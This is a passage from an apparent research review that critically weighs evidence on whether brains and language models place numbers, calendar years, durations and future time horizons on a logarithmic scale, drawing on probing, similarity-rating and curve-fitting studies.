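At longer horizons, researchers have to rely on what people report and on brain scans, which average over many neurons. Brietzke and Meyer (2021), in *Temporal self-compression*, asked 178 people to rate their personality at three-month steps from a year ago to a year ahead. Ratings changed quickly around the present and then levelled off. In a brain-imaging study with 43 people, activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex also differed most between the present self and the self three months away, and differed less between more distant selves.

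Brietzke and Meyer describe the compression as logarithmic, but they mainly tested whether there was any. Their whole-brain analysis compared two models that both included compression and differed on whether the brain keeps past and future selves apart. Another of their experiments used uneven steps: tomorrow, a week, a month, and then every three months up to a year. Ratings rose by roughly the same amount at each step. On a logarithmic scale, the step from a day to a week would be nearly seven times as large as the step from nine months to a year.

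There was also much less compression when people rated someone else, the German chancellor Angela Merkel, and no brain region fitted the logarithmic model for her. If people had a general compressed timeline of months, it should have affected both sets of ratings. The effect may therefore have more to do with how people think about themselves than with how they represent time. *The Role of Perspective in Mental Time Travel* found a similar split when people imagined moving one, three or five years through time. They took longer to cover the same span when they started from the past or present than from the future, but only when they imagined their own lives. (People also give compressed estimates of how long future delays feel, which psychologists have linked to impatience.)

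### From eight seconds to a hundred years

A century is about 400 million times as long as the delay in the rat experiment. Cao and colleagues find it hard to imagine sequences of time cells that last for hours or days, but they think other mechanisms could produce a logarithmic scale over longer periods. They cite a study in which the similarity between hippocampal activity patterns for two real-life memories fell with the logarithm of the time between the events, for gaps of up to weeks. In another study, people placed events from their lives on a timeline, and their accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of time over decades.

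Memory also behaves similarly at very different timescales. Recalling one word from a list tends to bring its neighbours to mind, and the same happens with news events spread over weeks and months. This fits Howard and Shankar's argument that a system should treat all timescales alike when the one that will matter can't be known in advance. However, these findings all concern the past, and a brain could organise its memories this way without using the same scale for the future.

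Another difference is that a rat's time cells respond to a delay the rat is living through, while a person deciding about the next hundred years is usually given that horizon as a number and a unit, as a language model is. Number neurons may therefore be the closer comparison, although the monkeys in those experiments saw dots, not written numbers. A direct test in people would compare brain activity for outcomes due in 1, 10, 100 and 110 years, including outcomes that affect only strangers. Brietzke and Meyer's scans went no further than one year ahead.

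## Do language models place numbers, years and durations on a logarithmic scale?

The language models that researchers have examined place plain numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. The distance between two numbers' representations usually follows their ratio more closely than their difference, although the same vectors also encode exact digits in a form that isn't logarithmic. The evidence for durations is weaker because it doesn't separate the length of a duration from the unit used to express it. For calendar years, the apparent compression may partly reflect how much text exists about each year.

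### Rival accounts of number codes

Different research groups have reported that models encode numbers logarithmically, linearly, digit by digit or as sets of waves. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers close to 10, 100, 1,000 and further powers of ten, and recorded the vector each model was about to use to repeat the number. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the single direction along which these vectors differed most. They also used partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a direction that predicts the numbers' values. The table shows the ratio of each gap between neighbouring powers of ten to the gap before it, so 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means linear spacing.

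| Model | Gap ratio with PCA | Gap ratio with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing in every model is close to logarithmic or even more compressed, while with PLS it ranges from nearly logarithmic to linear across the same models. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust the PCA results more because PLS fits its direction to the plain values, which pulls the spacing towards a linear scale.

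PCA has a weakness too, since the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to magnitude. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the numbers along this direction matched their true order only loosely (rank correlation 0.41). The team also tested random letter strings as long as the numbers. The main direction explained less of the variation for letters (16–24%) than for numbers (31–60%), but in Pythia the letters had a gap ratio of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers' 0.54, and were nearly as well ordered. A number's length in digits is close to its base-10 logarithm, so a model that represented only length would appear to have a logarithmic scale.

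Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, simply asked six models how similar two numbers were, for every pair from 0 to 999. They compared the answers with a distance that depends only on the ratio:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

The ratio-based distance, which includes a tiny constant to handle zero, is 0.5 between 10 and 20 but 0.09 between 100 and 110. On average, it explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73%. Keeping edit distance but replacing the ratio-based distance with the plain difference lowered it to 57%.

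However, a model could give these ratings regardless of how it spaces numbers internally, because it only needs to have learned that people call 500 and 510 similar. Marjieh and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors to predict logarithmic distance, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance. Because the probe was trained to make this prediction, the result doesn't show how the vectors themselves are spaced.

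The same caution applies to the best-known evidence for a linear code. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained linear probes to read the numbers off. For numerical stability, the probes predicted $\log_2 x$ instead of $x$. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the probe, which reads out a logarithm. Zhu and colleagues did not compare linear targets with logarithmic ones, although Cacioli presents the study as finding that linear targets do better. Their result is compatible with logarithmic spacing but doesn't test it.

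The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of the recovered numbers were within 1% of the true value, which is hard to reconcile with the models' ability to add exactly. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a more exact code by probing for each digit separately. They trained probes to place each digit on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours, and recovered every digit of numbers up to 2,000 about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they placed the whole value on one circle, they recovered it less than 1% of the time.

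Levy and Geva then moved a digit's position halfway round its circle in Llama, which should change the digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325. This produced the exact number intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. Llama's mistakes also looked more like errors in individual digits than like imprecise magnitudes. When two numbers differed in only one digit, Llama picked the larger 94% of the time if that digit was the units, 97% if it was the tens and 92% if it was the hundreds. A model comparing sizes on an imprecise number line should have done best on the hundreds.

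In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted sine and cosine waves of many periods to identify almost every integer from 0 to 999 from the vector a model starts with, before any layer has processed it. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which did well at arithmetic without a clear wave pattern. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this to later layers and ordinary sentences, where wave-based probes recovered the number more than 90% of the time in most cases. The same method worked for months and days of the week.

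Waves on their own would contradict a logarithmic scale. If a code has waves with periods $T$ and amplitudes $A_T$, the squared distance between $m$ and $n$ is

$$\sum_T 4A_T^2 \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi (m-n)}{T}\right)$$

This formula depends only on the difference $m - n$, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110. Any dependence on ratios must come from other parts of the vector.

A model could encode a number's rough size and also represent the number with waves or digits. A score that counts only exact matches favours encodings based on waves or digits, while a correlation across several orders of magnitude mostly reflects rough size. Levy and Geva allow that models may use several encodings at once. Kadlčík and colleagues describe earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found a helix, which combines repeating components with one that increases steadily.

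### Magnitude across notations

If a model represents magnitude and not just strings of digits, its representation of a number should stay similar when the notation changes. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, 2026) tested this with questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ is larger than 580. A single linear probe, trained on both decimal and scientific notation, recovered numbers from Mistral-7B with a median error of 2.3% in a fixed prompt and 19% in scientific papers. But a probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, explaining 34% or 56% of the variance depending on which notation it was trained on. The model may have a partly separate scale for each notation, though one probe can learn to read both.

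The probes distinguish close numbers poorly, as they might if the model compressed magnitudes. Yuchi and colleagues used them to estimate both numbers in a question and then compared the estimates. Accuracy dropped once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. But a different probe, trained to identify the larger number after the model had processed both, was right 94–99% of the time, and in four of the seven models it stayed much more reliable for close pairs. The network still contained the information needed to tell close numbers apart, even though the estimated magnitudes were too noisy to distinguish them.

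The models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time, so they also failed to use information that a simple probe could read. All seven were small open models, and the much larger GPT-4.1 got 94% right.

### Comparing whole patterns of distances

Cacioli tried to resolve the dispute with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of distances and doesn't need a trained probe. For each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, Cacioli averaged a model's vectors over five sentences, then measured the distance between each of the 325 pairs. Cacioli also calculated the distances on a logarithmic scale and on a linear one, ranked the pairs from closest to furthest in each list, and checked how well the model's ranking agreed with the other two. For example, the distance between 1 and 10 is slightly smaller than the distance between 90 and 100 on a linear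 scale, but 22 times as large on a logarithmic one.

The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli also gave them 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, and analysed the upper half of each model's layers. The correlation with the logarithmic prediction ranged from .68 to .96 across all 96 combinations of model, layer and type of quantity. (Cacioli also gives .68 as the lowest share of variance explained, so one of these figures may be wrong.) The linear scale never fitted best. For numbers in Llama, correlations at the best layers were .93–.96 with the logarithmic prediction and .51–.69 with the linear one.

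A version of Llama without instruction training had equally strong logarithmic geometry, so the pattern seems to form while the model learns to predict text. Cacioli later found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B, with somewhat lower correlations.

The number of digits doesn't seem to explain the result for numbers. When Cacioli separated its effect from that of the number's logarithm, the logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits for 8–15%. The test provides much less evidence about circular or wave codes. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, so a code for the last digit would barely distinguish them. Cacioli had also planned to look for periodic patterns only if the logarithmic and power-law curves fitted poorly, and they didn't. A study with numbers like 47, 113 and 386 would better measure how much each code contributes to the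 distances.

Rankings also can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressed scales, as Cacioli acknowledges. Cacioli also checked whether models represent small numbers more precisely, defining precision as one divided by the distance between neighbouring test values and expecting it to fall as numbers grew. It fell at 31 of 33 layers in Llama but at none in Qwen, and the result for Mistral's numbers was also negative. It's unclear how much this counts against a logarithmic scale, because the test values were unevenly spaced, and on a logarithmic scale the gaps between neighbours would shrink and widen several times along the list.

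### Durations

A logarithm fits durations less well than it fits numbers. A power law fit durations better at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 of the 16 in Mistral, which Cacioli takes to mean that the compression of time is slightly weaker than logarithmic. That small difference can matter a lot over a wide range of durations. On a scale from one second to one year, a day falls 66% of the way along if the scale is logarithmic, and 46% if it follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1, for example. Extending the range from one year to a century would lengthen the logarithmic scale by 27% and the power-law scale by 71%.

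The bigger problem is that the prompts used everyday expressions with different units, and the models did not treat equal durations such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" as equal. Cacioli had committed in advance to using a single unit for every duration if this happened, but did not run that version. Some of the logarithmic pattern may therefore come from the order of the unit words. One could check this by testing whether the models place "90 minutes" between "1 hour" and "2 hours" or with the other durations given in minutes.

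The models also did no better than guessing at picking the longer of two durations. Llama was right on 47.9% of 900 pairs and Mistral on 47.1%. On pairs of numbers, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", they scored 78.5% and 74.8%. Llama's answers implied a Weber fraction of about 0.20, within the usual human range for numbers, although the uncertainty ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its answers depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio.

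Cacioli concludes that logarithmic geometry does not guarantee that a model can compare quantities. This may be right, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. Comparing one year with 200 days requires a conversion, which could fail even if the model represents both durations well. The wording of the question may also matter. Mistral scored 50% when comparing plain numbers, such as 47 and 83, in this format, because it kept choosing the option in the same position. With the prompts from the patching experiment, both models got more than 97% of such comparisons right. The prompt might therefore explain the failure on durations as well. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the leading models of late 2026 can compare durations.

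### Which layers affect the answer

To test whether the models use the logarithmic direction when they compare numbers, Cacioli next shifted activations along it and compared the change in an answer's probability with the change from shifts in ten random directions. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic geometry is modest, the probability changed by 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times as much as for a random shift. At layer 23, where the geometry is clearest, it changed by only 1.2 times as much as for a random shift.

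The contrast was weaker in Mistral, at 2.9 times for an early layer and 2.3 times for the layer with the clearest geometry. All these prompts were about numbers, so they did not test whether the models use their representations of duration.

Work by Zhu and colleagues suggests why late layers might not matter. In another version of Mistral, they copied activations from one addition problem into another. Before layer 14, replacing the activations at the number's position changed the model's answer. After layer 20, this had little effect, but replacing the activations at the last word position did change the answer. By then, the model had apparently already extracted the information required for the sum from the number's position. Cacioli derived the logarithmic direction from activations at that position, where a well-organised representation could persist long after the rest of the network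 has stopped using it.

The copying experiment is also evidence that the model does arithmetic on digits rather than magnitudes. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at the 6 in 5,678 with one from a 9, the model added 1,234 to 5,978. Only that digit changed, even though a probe at that position could read off the value of the number so far.

### Calendar years

A logarithmic scale for years needs a starting point. A scale that starts at year 0 is almost linear between 1525 and 2524, because those years differ by a factor of only 1.66. The more interesting possibility is a scale that starts from the present, on which years get closer together the further they are from now.

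Li and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, four sizes of Llama 3 and six of Qwen2.5. The team then measured how well three distances predicted the ratings: the difference between the logarithms of the years themselves, the edit distance, and a distance centred on 2025. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of 2025, the last of these is

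$$d(i,j) = \big|\ln|2025-i| - \ln|2025-j|\big|$$

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms add. The years 2015 and 2005 were 10 and 20 years ago, and this distance puts them as far apart as 1825 and 1625, which were 200 and 400 years ago.

The distance centred on 2025 gave the best fit in six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama and Qwen models. It did best in Qwen2.5-14B, explaining 63% of the variation, compared with 54% for the logarithm of the year. The logarithm of the year gave a better fit for Gemini, and edit distance did so for two of the Qwen models. None of the measures explained any of the variation in the two smallest Llama models.

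The centred distance is an imperfect test for a sense of the present. When Li and colleagues replaced "year" with "number" in the prompt, it explained 65% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 54% for years. Yet there is no obvious reason for 2025 to be special among plain numbers. A simpler analysis, which located the point where neighbouring years seemed least alike, gives better evidence of a sense of the present. In five of the models, that point fell between 2010 and 2024.

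Li and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers of the ten open models for neurons that responded more strongly to "Year" followed by four digits than to "Number" followed by the same digits. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of neurons met their criteria. In several of the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future, steeply at first and then more gradually. A logarithm fit best at layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, where it explained 76% of the variation for past years. They chose that layer after fitting all of them, which inflates that figure, and another curve that rises quickly and then flattens might have fit equally well.

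Probes also suggest that the centred scale develops gradually across layers. In the Qwen models, the logarithm of the year was easiest to read in early layers, and the distance from 2025 was easiest to read in later ones. In larger Llama models, both were about equally readable by the final layers.

A model needs to represent years at even intervals to calculate that 1990 to 2010 is as long as 1890 to 1910. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested how well linear probes could recover days, months and years from models' activations.

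This 2026 study found that, in widely used languages, models that arranged years in a more orderly line did better at date arithmetic and similar tasks. A model can have such a line and still rate distant years as alike, just as it can represent both a number's exact digits and its rough magnitude.

### Why future years look alike

The models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. A scale centred on 2025 doesn't explain this difference, because it puts 2125 and 2225 exactly as far apart as 1925 and 1825.

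Models may compress the future more than the past, or there may be very little text about individual future years. Documents about 1825 and 1925 describe different events, people and prices, but few documents mention 2325 or 2326, and those that do contain little to distinguish the two. A model that learns what a year means from the words around it would form nearly the same representation for 2325 and 2326.

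Li and colleagues suggest this explanation for their embedding models, which also place future years close together. Nobody asked those models to rate anything, so the effect can't depend on how a chatbot interprets the word "similar". The neurons also respond differently to past and future, but either explanation could account for that.

Scarce text might even explain the compression of the past. If writers say less about 1535 than about 1995, distant years will have less to distinguish them, and similarity will rise with distance from the present even in a model with no internal timeline. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at future years that people write about unusually often. For example, 2050 and 2100 appear far more often in climate targets and population forecasts than 2063 or 2117. If the amount of text matters most, 2050 should stand out from its neighbours,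 but it should not if the scale depends only on distance from the present. Researchers could also train a small model on invented histories of the 2300s, as detailed as real histories of the 1700s, and see whether the asymmetry disappears.

Until someone runs such a test, the ratings are weak evidence that models compress future time in particular. The ratings also concern dates, and a model needs the current year to convert 2125 into a delay of about a century. Gupta and Shenk avoid that step by stating the horizon directly, in phrases such as "in five years".

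## Do language models place future horizons on a logarithmic scale?

The evidence fits a logarithmic scale, but it fits a simple ordering almost as well. Gupta and Shenk's results from seven language models rule out a linear scale, at least along the one direction they measured. However, their ten horizons, from one day to 500 years, are nearly evenly spaced in log time, so a model that encoded only their order would have given much the same result.

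### How the measurement worked

Four of the models were from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The others were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the test sentences.

Gupta and Shenk used one set of sentences to find the direction, with 7,469 items after they removed duplicates. A typical item was "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings", with "this afternoon" added for the short version and "in five years" for the long one. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to distinguish short horizons from long ones, and took the difference between the probe's weights for the two classes as the direction. The best probes were about 99% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

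The graded set contained 543 scenarios about waiting for an event, 287 of them distinct. Each had ten versions that differed only in the time phrase. In one scenario, a family is waiting for a child to be born tomorrow, next week and so on, up to "in five hundred years". Gupta and Shenk averaged the activations for each horizon, projected the ten averages onto the probe's direction and fitted a straight line to the projections against the logarithm of the number of days.

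The logarithmic fit's R², averaged over layers, ranged from 0.905 for Pythia-12B to 0.954 for Qwen3-14B. It reached 0.983 in the deepest quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers. If positions had been proportional to days, R² would have been only 0.39, because 50 years would fall a tenth of the way along the scale.

"Next year" and "in fifty years" had the same label in the probe's training data, so the probe could have separated short horizons from long ones while placing the long ones in any order. The averages still follow the order of the horizons, which is evidence of an ordered representation.

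It is less clear what kind of horizon the order reflects. The graded sentences describe when an awaited event will happen, and the training sentences describe when someone should act. Neither set is about how far ahead a person should count the consequences of a decision, which is the horizon that matters most for planning.

### Order or logarithm?

The table shows where each phrase would fall on a scale from 0 to 1 if a model spaced the horizons logarithmically, and where it would fall if the model only put them in order at equal steps.

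| Phrase | Days | Logarithm (base 10) | Position if logarithmic | Position if only ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| next week | 7 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| next month | 30 | 1.48 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| in six months | 182 | 2.26 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| next year | 365 | 2.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| in five years | 1,825 | 3.26 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| in a decade | 3,650 | 3.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
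| in fifty years | 18,250 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| in a century | 36,500 | 4.56 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| in five hundred years | 182,500 | 5.26 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.1. With $x$ for a phrase's rank from 1 to 10 and $y$ for the logarithm of its days, the squared correlation is

$$r^2 = \frac{\left[\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})\right]^2}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2} = \frac{45.95^2}{82.5 \times 25.85} \approx 0.99$$

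A model that placed the ten phrases at equal steps, without representing how long any of them lasts, would therefore get an R² of 0.99 in the logarithmic fit. None of the seven models had an average R² that high. The equal-step and logarithmic accounts differ over 1% of the variation, which is less than the 5–10% that the logarithmic fit leaves unexplained.

Gupta and Shenk tested rank as an alternative to the logarithm. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for closer fits and adds 2 points for each adjustable parameter. Rank scored 2.6 to 4.8 points worse than the logarithm, depending on the model. Under the rule they had adopted, a difference of up to 6 points is inconclusive. With ten data points and the same number of parameters in both fits, the difference equals $10\ln(\text{error}_{\text{rank}}/\text{error}_{\text{log}})$, where each error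 is a sum of squared residuals. Rank's error was about 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as the logarithm's. In Qwen3-14B, that would mean an R² of roughly 0.94 for rank, compared with 0.954 for the logarithm.

They nevertheless conclude that the models represent the magnitude of time and not just its order, because the logarithm did better than rank in 97.4% of the fits across layers. But those fits are far from independent, since each layer inherits most of its residual stream from the previous layer and every fit uses the same ten phrases.

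The logarithm could also fit better than rank even if the models' steps have nothing to do with the ratios between durations. Its first three steps average 0.75 and its last six average 0.50, so it flattens at long horizons compared with rank. Any curve that also levels off there will tend to fit the logarithm better. More specific evidence would be steps that alternate in size from six months onwards, as they do on a logarithmic scale: 0.30 from six months to a year, 0.70 from one year to five, then 0.30 again, and so on. An overall R² doesn't show whether the models' steps alternate this way.

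### Power laws, bends and S-curves

Gupta and Shenk also fitted a power law, two straight lines joined at a bend, and an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), the last two with log days as the input. The table gives each alternative's AIC minus the logarithm's, so a negative number means the alternative did better. The last column adds the standard correction for small samples, which they did not use but which matters with only ten points.

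| Rival to the logarithm | Difference in AIC across the seven models | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +2.6 to +4.8 | +2.6 to +4.8 |
| Power law | +2.0 | about +6 |
| Two-piece line | −19.6 to −10.7 | −8.6 to +0.3 |
| Sigmoid | −13.0 to −7.9 | −2.0 to +3.1 |

The power law scored worse than the logarithm only because it has one more parameter. Its fitted exponent shrank towards zero, where a power law becomes a logarithm, so the two curves fitted equally well. This is good evidence against milder compression, such as a square root, along the probe's direction, but it doesn't distinguish a logarithmic scale from one based on rank.

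By uncorrected AIC, the two-piece line (R² about 0.99) and the sigmoid (about 0.97) fit decisively better than the logarithm in every model. Gupta and Shenk left both out of their final comparison because each contains the logarithm as a special case. That is a weak reason, since AIC already penalizes extra parameters, and the power law they kept also contains the logarithm as a limit. But ten averages are too few to settle the shape, and uncorrected AIC penalizes four-parameter curves too lightly with so few points. After the correction, the sigmoid has no clear advantage, and the two-piece line remains decisively better only in Gemma, Llama and Pythia.

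Gupta and Shenk attribute the better fits of curves with a bend to mild saturation at horizons of several centuries, mostly in late layers. If they are right, these models place a century and five centuries closer together than a logarithm would, and the logarithmic description works least well for the far future.

The saturation may have causes other than how models treat centuries. A probe that must give one year and fifty years the same label will favour directions along which long horizons look alike. The saturation could also occur because the scale ends there. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied ordered words, such as historical years, whose chance of appearing together depends only on how far apart they are. They proved that a simple word-embedding model trained on such text arranges the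 words along a curve made of waves. The main wave rises steeply in the middle of the range and levels off towards both ends, whatever the words mean. If horizon phrases behave similarly, "in five hundred years" could sit close to "in a century" because few longer horizons appear in the text.

### Words or durations?

Each horizon in the graded set has only one wording, so the test can't distinguish a representation of ten years from a representation of the words "in a decade". Four of the ten phrases ("next year", "in five years", "in a decade" and "in fifty years") also occur in the probe's training sentences, and the probe learned all four as long. Two more resemble training phrases, since the training set includes "by the end of the century", and "in five hundred years" follows the pattern of "in five years". None of the short phrases in training began with "in" or "next", so a probe could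 place several graded phrases partly by their vocabulary. In Gemma2-2B, the probe for stated horizons peaked at layer 1 of 26, before the network had done much processing.

Pythia-12B's results are another reason for caution, because a good logarithmic fit evidently doesn't require a model to use horizons well. Given two worked examples, Pythia correctly labelled stated horizons as short or long 62.7% of the time, not far above guessing, yet its ten averages fitted a logarithm with an R² of 0.905. The format of the question may have lowered its accuracy. Cacioli found the same gap between geometry and performance for durations.

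A model might produce a logarithmic scale without combining number and unit into a duration. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. When two metric lengths were close, which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's preference, while the true difference in length explained 2%. The logarithm of a quantity is the logarithm of its number plus the logarithm of its unit, so a probe that adds up separate traces of "fifty" and "years" could output something close to log time. Sasaki and colleagues tested length and mass, not time, but the graded phrases mix numbers and units in the same way.

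### A curved path through the layers

The logarithmic pattern describes positions along a single direction, but the full vectors follow a much more crooked path. Gupta and Shenk reduced the activations to their ten main components and drew a smooth curve through the ten phrases' averages in order. They then calculated the curve's tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A straight line has a tortuosity of 1. If all ten phrases were equally far from one another, the tortuosity would be at least 9, because the curve would cross nine gaps, each as long as the distance between its ends.

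After the first layer, the ratio was 7.3 to 8.0 in the four Qwen models, so the phrases started out almost unrelated. Averaged over each third of the network, the ratio ranged from 3.3 to 6.2 across all seven models, and it was lowest in the middle third in most of them. Gemma's path straightened steadily with depth, while Llama's straightened early and then bent again. None of these averages is below 3, although Gupta and Shenk describe the ratio in their main text as falling towards 1.

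Distances along the curve were also irregular. Their correlation with the distances between the horizons averaged 0.81 in Gemma2-2B and 0.18 in Qwen3-4B. If the horizons were evenly spaced along the curve, the correlation would be close to 1, whether they were measured by rank or by logarithm. A later part of the network would receive a compressed scale if it read the probe's direction, but might receive something quite different if it read several directions at once.

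The curve may mean little between its ten points. Gupta and Shenk took the method from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which used it for weekdays, months, ages and letters. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later tested whether the stretches between weekdays on such a curve represent anything, and found seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. Unlike weekdays, durations do have values in between, but nobody has checked whether "in twenty years" falls on the curve between a decade and fifty years.

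Gupta and Shenk found that, in most cases, steering activations along a straight line looked as natural as steering along the curve. They took this as secondary evidence that the encoding is nearly linear. But they measured the result with a short-versus-long probe in the final layer, which can't show whether a point halfway along the path represents an intermediate horizon.

In most models, R² rose towards the output, but the slope peaked in the early to middle layers and then fell. R² measures how closely the averages fit a line, regardless of how far apart they are. The slope measures how far a tenfold longer horizon moves the average, relative to the size of the activations. Activations grew 5-fold through the network in Gemma and 192-fold in the smallest Qwen, the two extremes, so horizon made up a shrinking share of the vector even as the averages fit the line better. The separation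 between short-horizon and long-horizon sentences also peaked in the first third of the network.

### Why averages don't show resolution

Fitting a curve to averages shows how a model spaces horizons but not how well it can tell them apart. Suppose the averages for one century and five centuries differed by half the standard deviation among sentences with the same horizon. With 500 sentences per horizon, that gap would be about eight standard errors, and resampling the sentences would consistently show it. But classifying a single sentence by its position along the direction would give the right horizon only about 60% of the time.

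Gupta and Shenk resampled their prompts 500 times to put confidence intervals on the fits. These intervals show how precise the averages are, but not how much the sentences for neighbouring horizons overlap. Their 99% accurate probes don't show this either, because they separated "today" from "in fifty years" rather than neighbouring horizons such as "in fifty years" and "in a century".

A scenario may well shift the horizon that a model represents. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of short stories about equally long events and asked which event felt longer. For example, an evening spent watching a ceiling fan should feel longer to the character than an evening of chores. The models showed every effect that human readers showed, and on average they chose the story predicted to feel longer 17 percentage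 points more often than people did. Bao and Srikumar studied only the models' answers, and a model can predict how time feels to people without distorting its own representation of time. But if context does shift that representation, averaging over hundreds of scenarios would hide the shift.

### Horizons the model has to infer

Instructions seldom state a time horizon, as Gupta and Shenk note. They built a second training set of 6,397 items with no time words. In one item, a household is either "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". They intended the short activities to take less than a week and the long ones more than a year.

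Probes separated inferred horizons about as well as stated ones, with peak accuracies around 99%. In every model, accuracy peaked later in the network for inferred horizons (31% to 58% of the way through) than for stated ones (4% to 33%). This is what one would expect if the network first has to work out what, for example, an estate plan involves.

The models themselves were much less accurate than the probes. They labelled 70–89% of the inferred horizons correctly, and six of the seven did worse on these than on stated horizons. A probe can reach 99% by picking up anything that reliably differs between the two kinds of activity, such as how abstract or ambitious the activity sounds, and shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out.

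In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) ran a more demanding check on Qwen3-32B. They trained probes on answers with explicit time markers, such as "the next 30 days" or "10 years", and tested them on answers without any. Accuracy fell from 96–99% to 77–83.5% (chance is 50%), so the model seems to represent stated and inferred horizons partly along the same direction. Mráz and Shenk warn that this direction may also encode urgency and abstraction, because their long-term answers tended to be about prevention and redesign and their short-term ones about containing damage.

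Rios-Sialer and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked a small Qwen model whether goals were short-term or long-term. In 46% of their pairs, the long-term goal was about a career or mastering a skill, like becoming a top chef, so the model could have identified it from words such as "top" and "professional". In all 15 of its clear mistakes, the model labeled a long-term goal as short-term.

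All of this evidence concerns two categories. No one seems to have tested whether models place inferred horizons on a graded scale, for example by comparing activities that take a week, a year, a decade and a century. Large errors would be unsurprising, since Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of 4 to 7. That is a shift of 0.6 to 0.85 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, as large as or larger than most of the steps between Gupta and Shenk's ten levels. However, those tasks took seconds, and a model may judge the length of human projects better than its own speed.

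### Replications and larger models

No independent group appears to have repeated the graded test. In the closest result, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found ordered clusters for 17 horizons from seconds to centuries, but they did not test the spacing. Justin Shenk co-wrote all three studies on horizons, so the studies share ideas and may share oversights. Gupta and Shenk plan to release their code and data on publication, which would let others look for the zigzag in the ten positions.

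Qwen3-32B is the largest model in which researchers have looked for a direction of this kind. Mráz and Shenk used no graded horizons, and they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. No comparable study exists of the far larger reasoning models that lead the field in late 2026, or of horizons that a model works out over a long chain of thought.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can read how many tokens a model still has to write. The probe's target was the plain count, so "linearly" in the title describes the readout. As with Zhu and colleagues' probes for numbers, this doesn't establish how the model spaces the values internally. The remaining token count is still closer to a planning horizon than a time mentioned in a prompt is, because it concerns what the model itself is about to do.

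## Does the compressed representation drive the model's choices?

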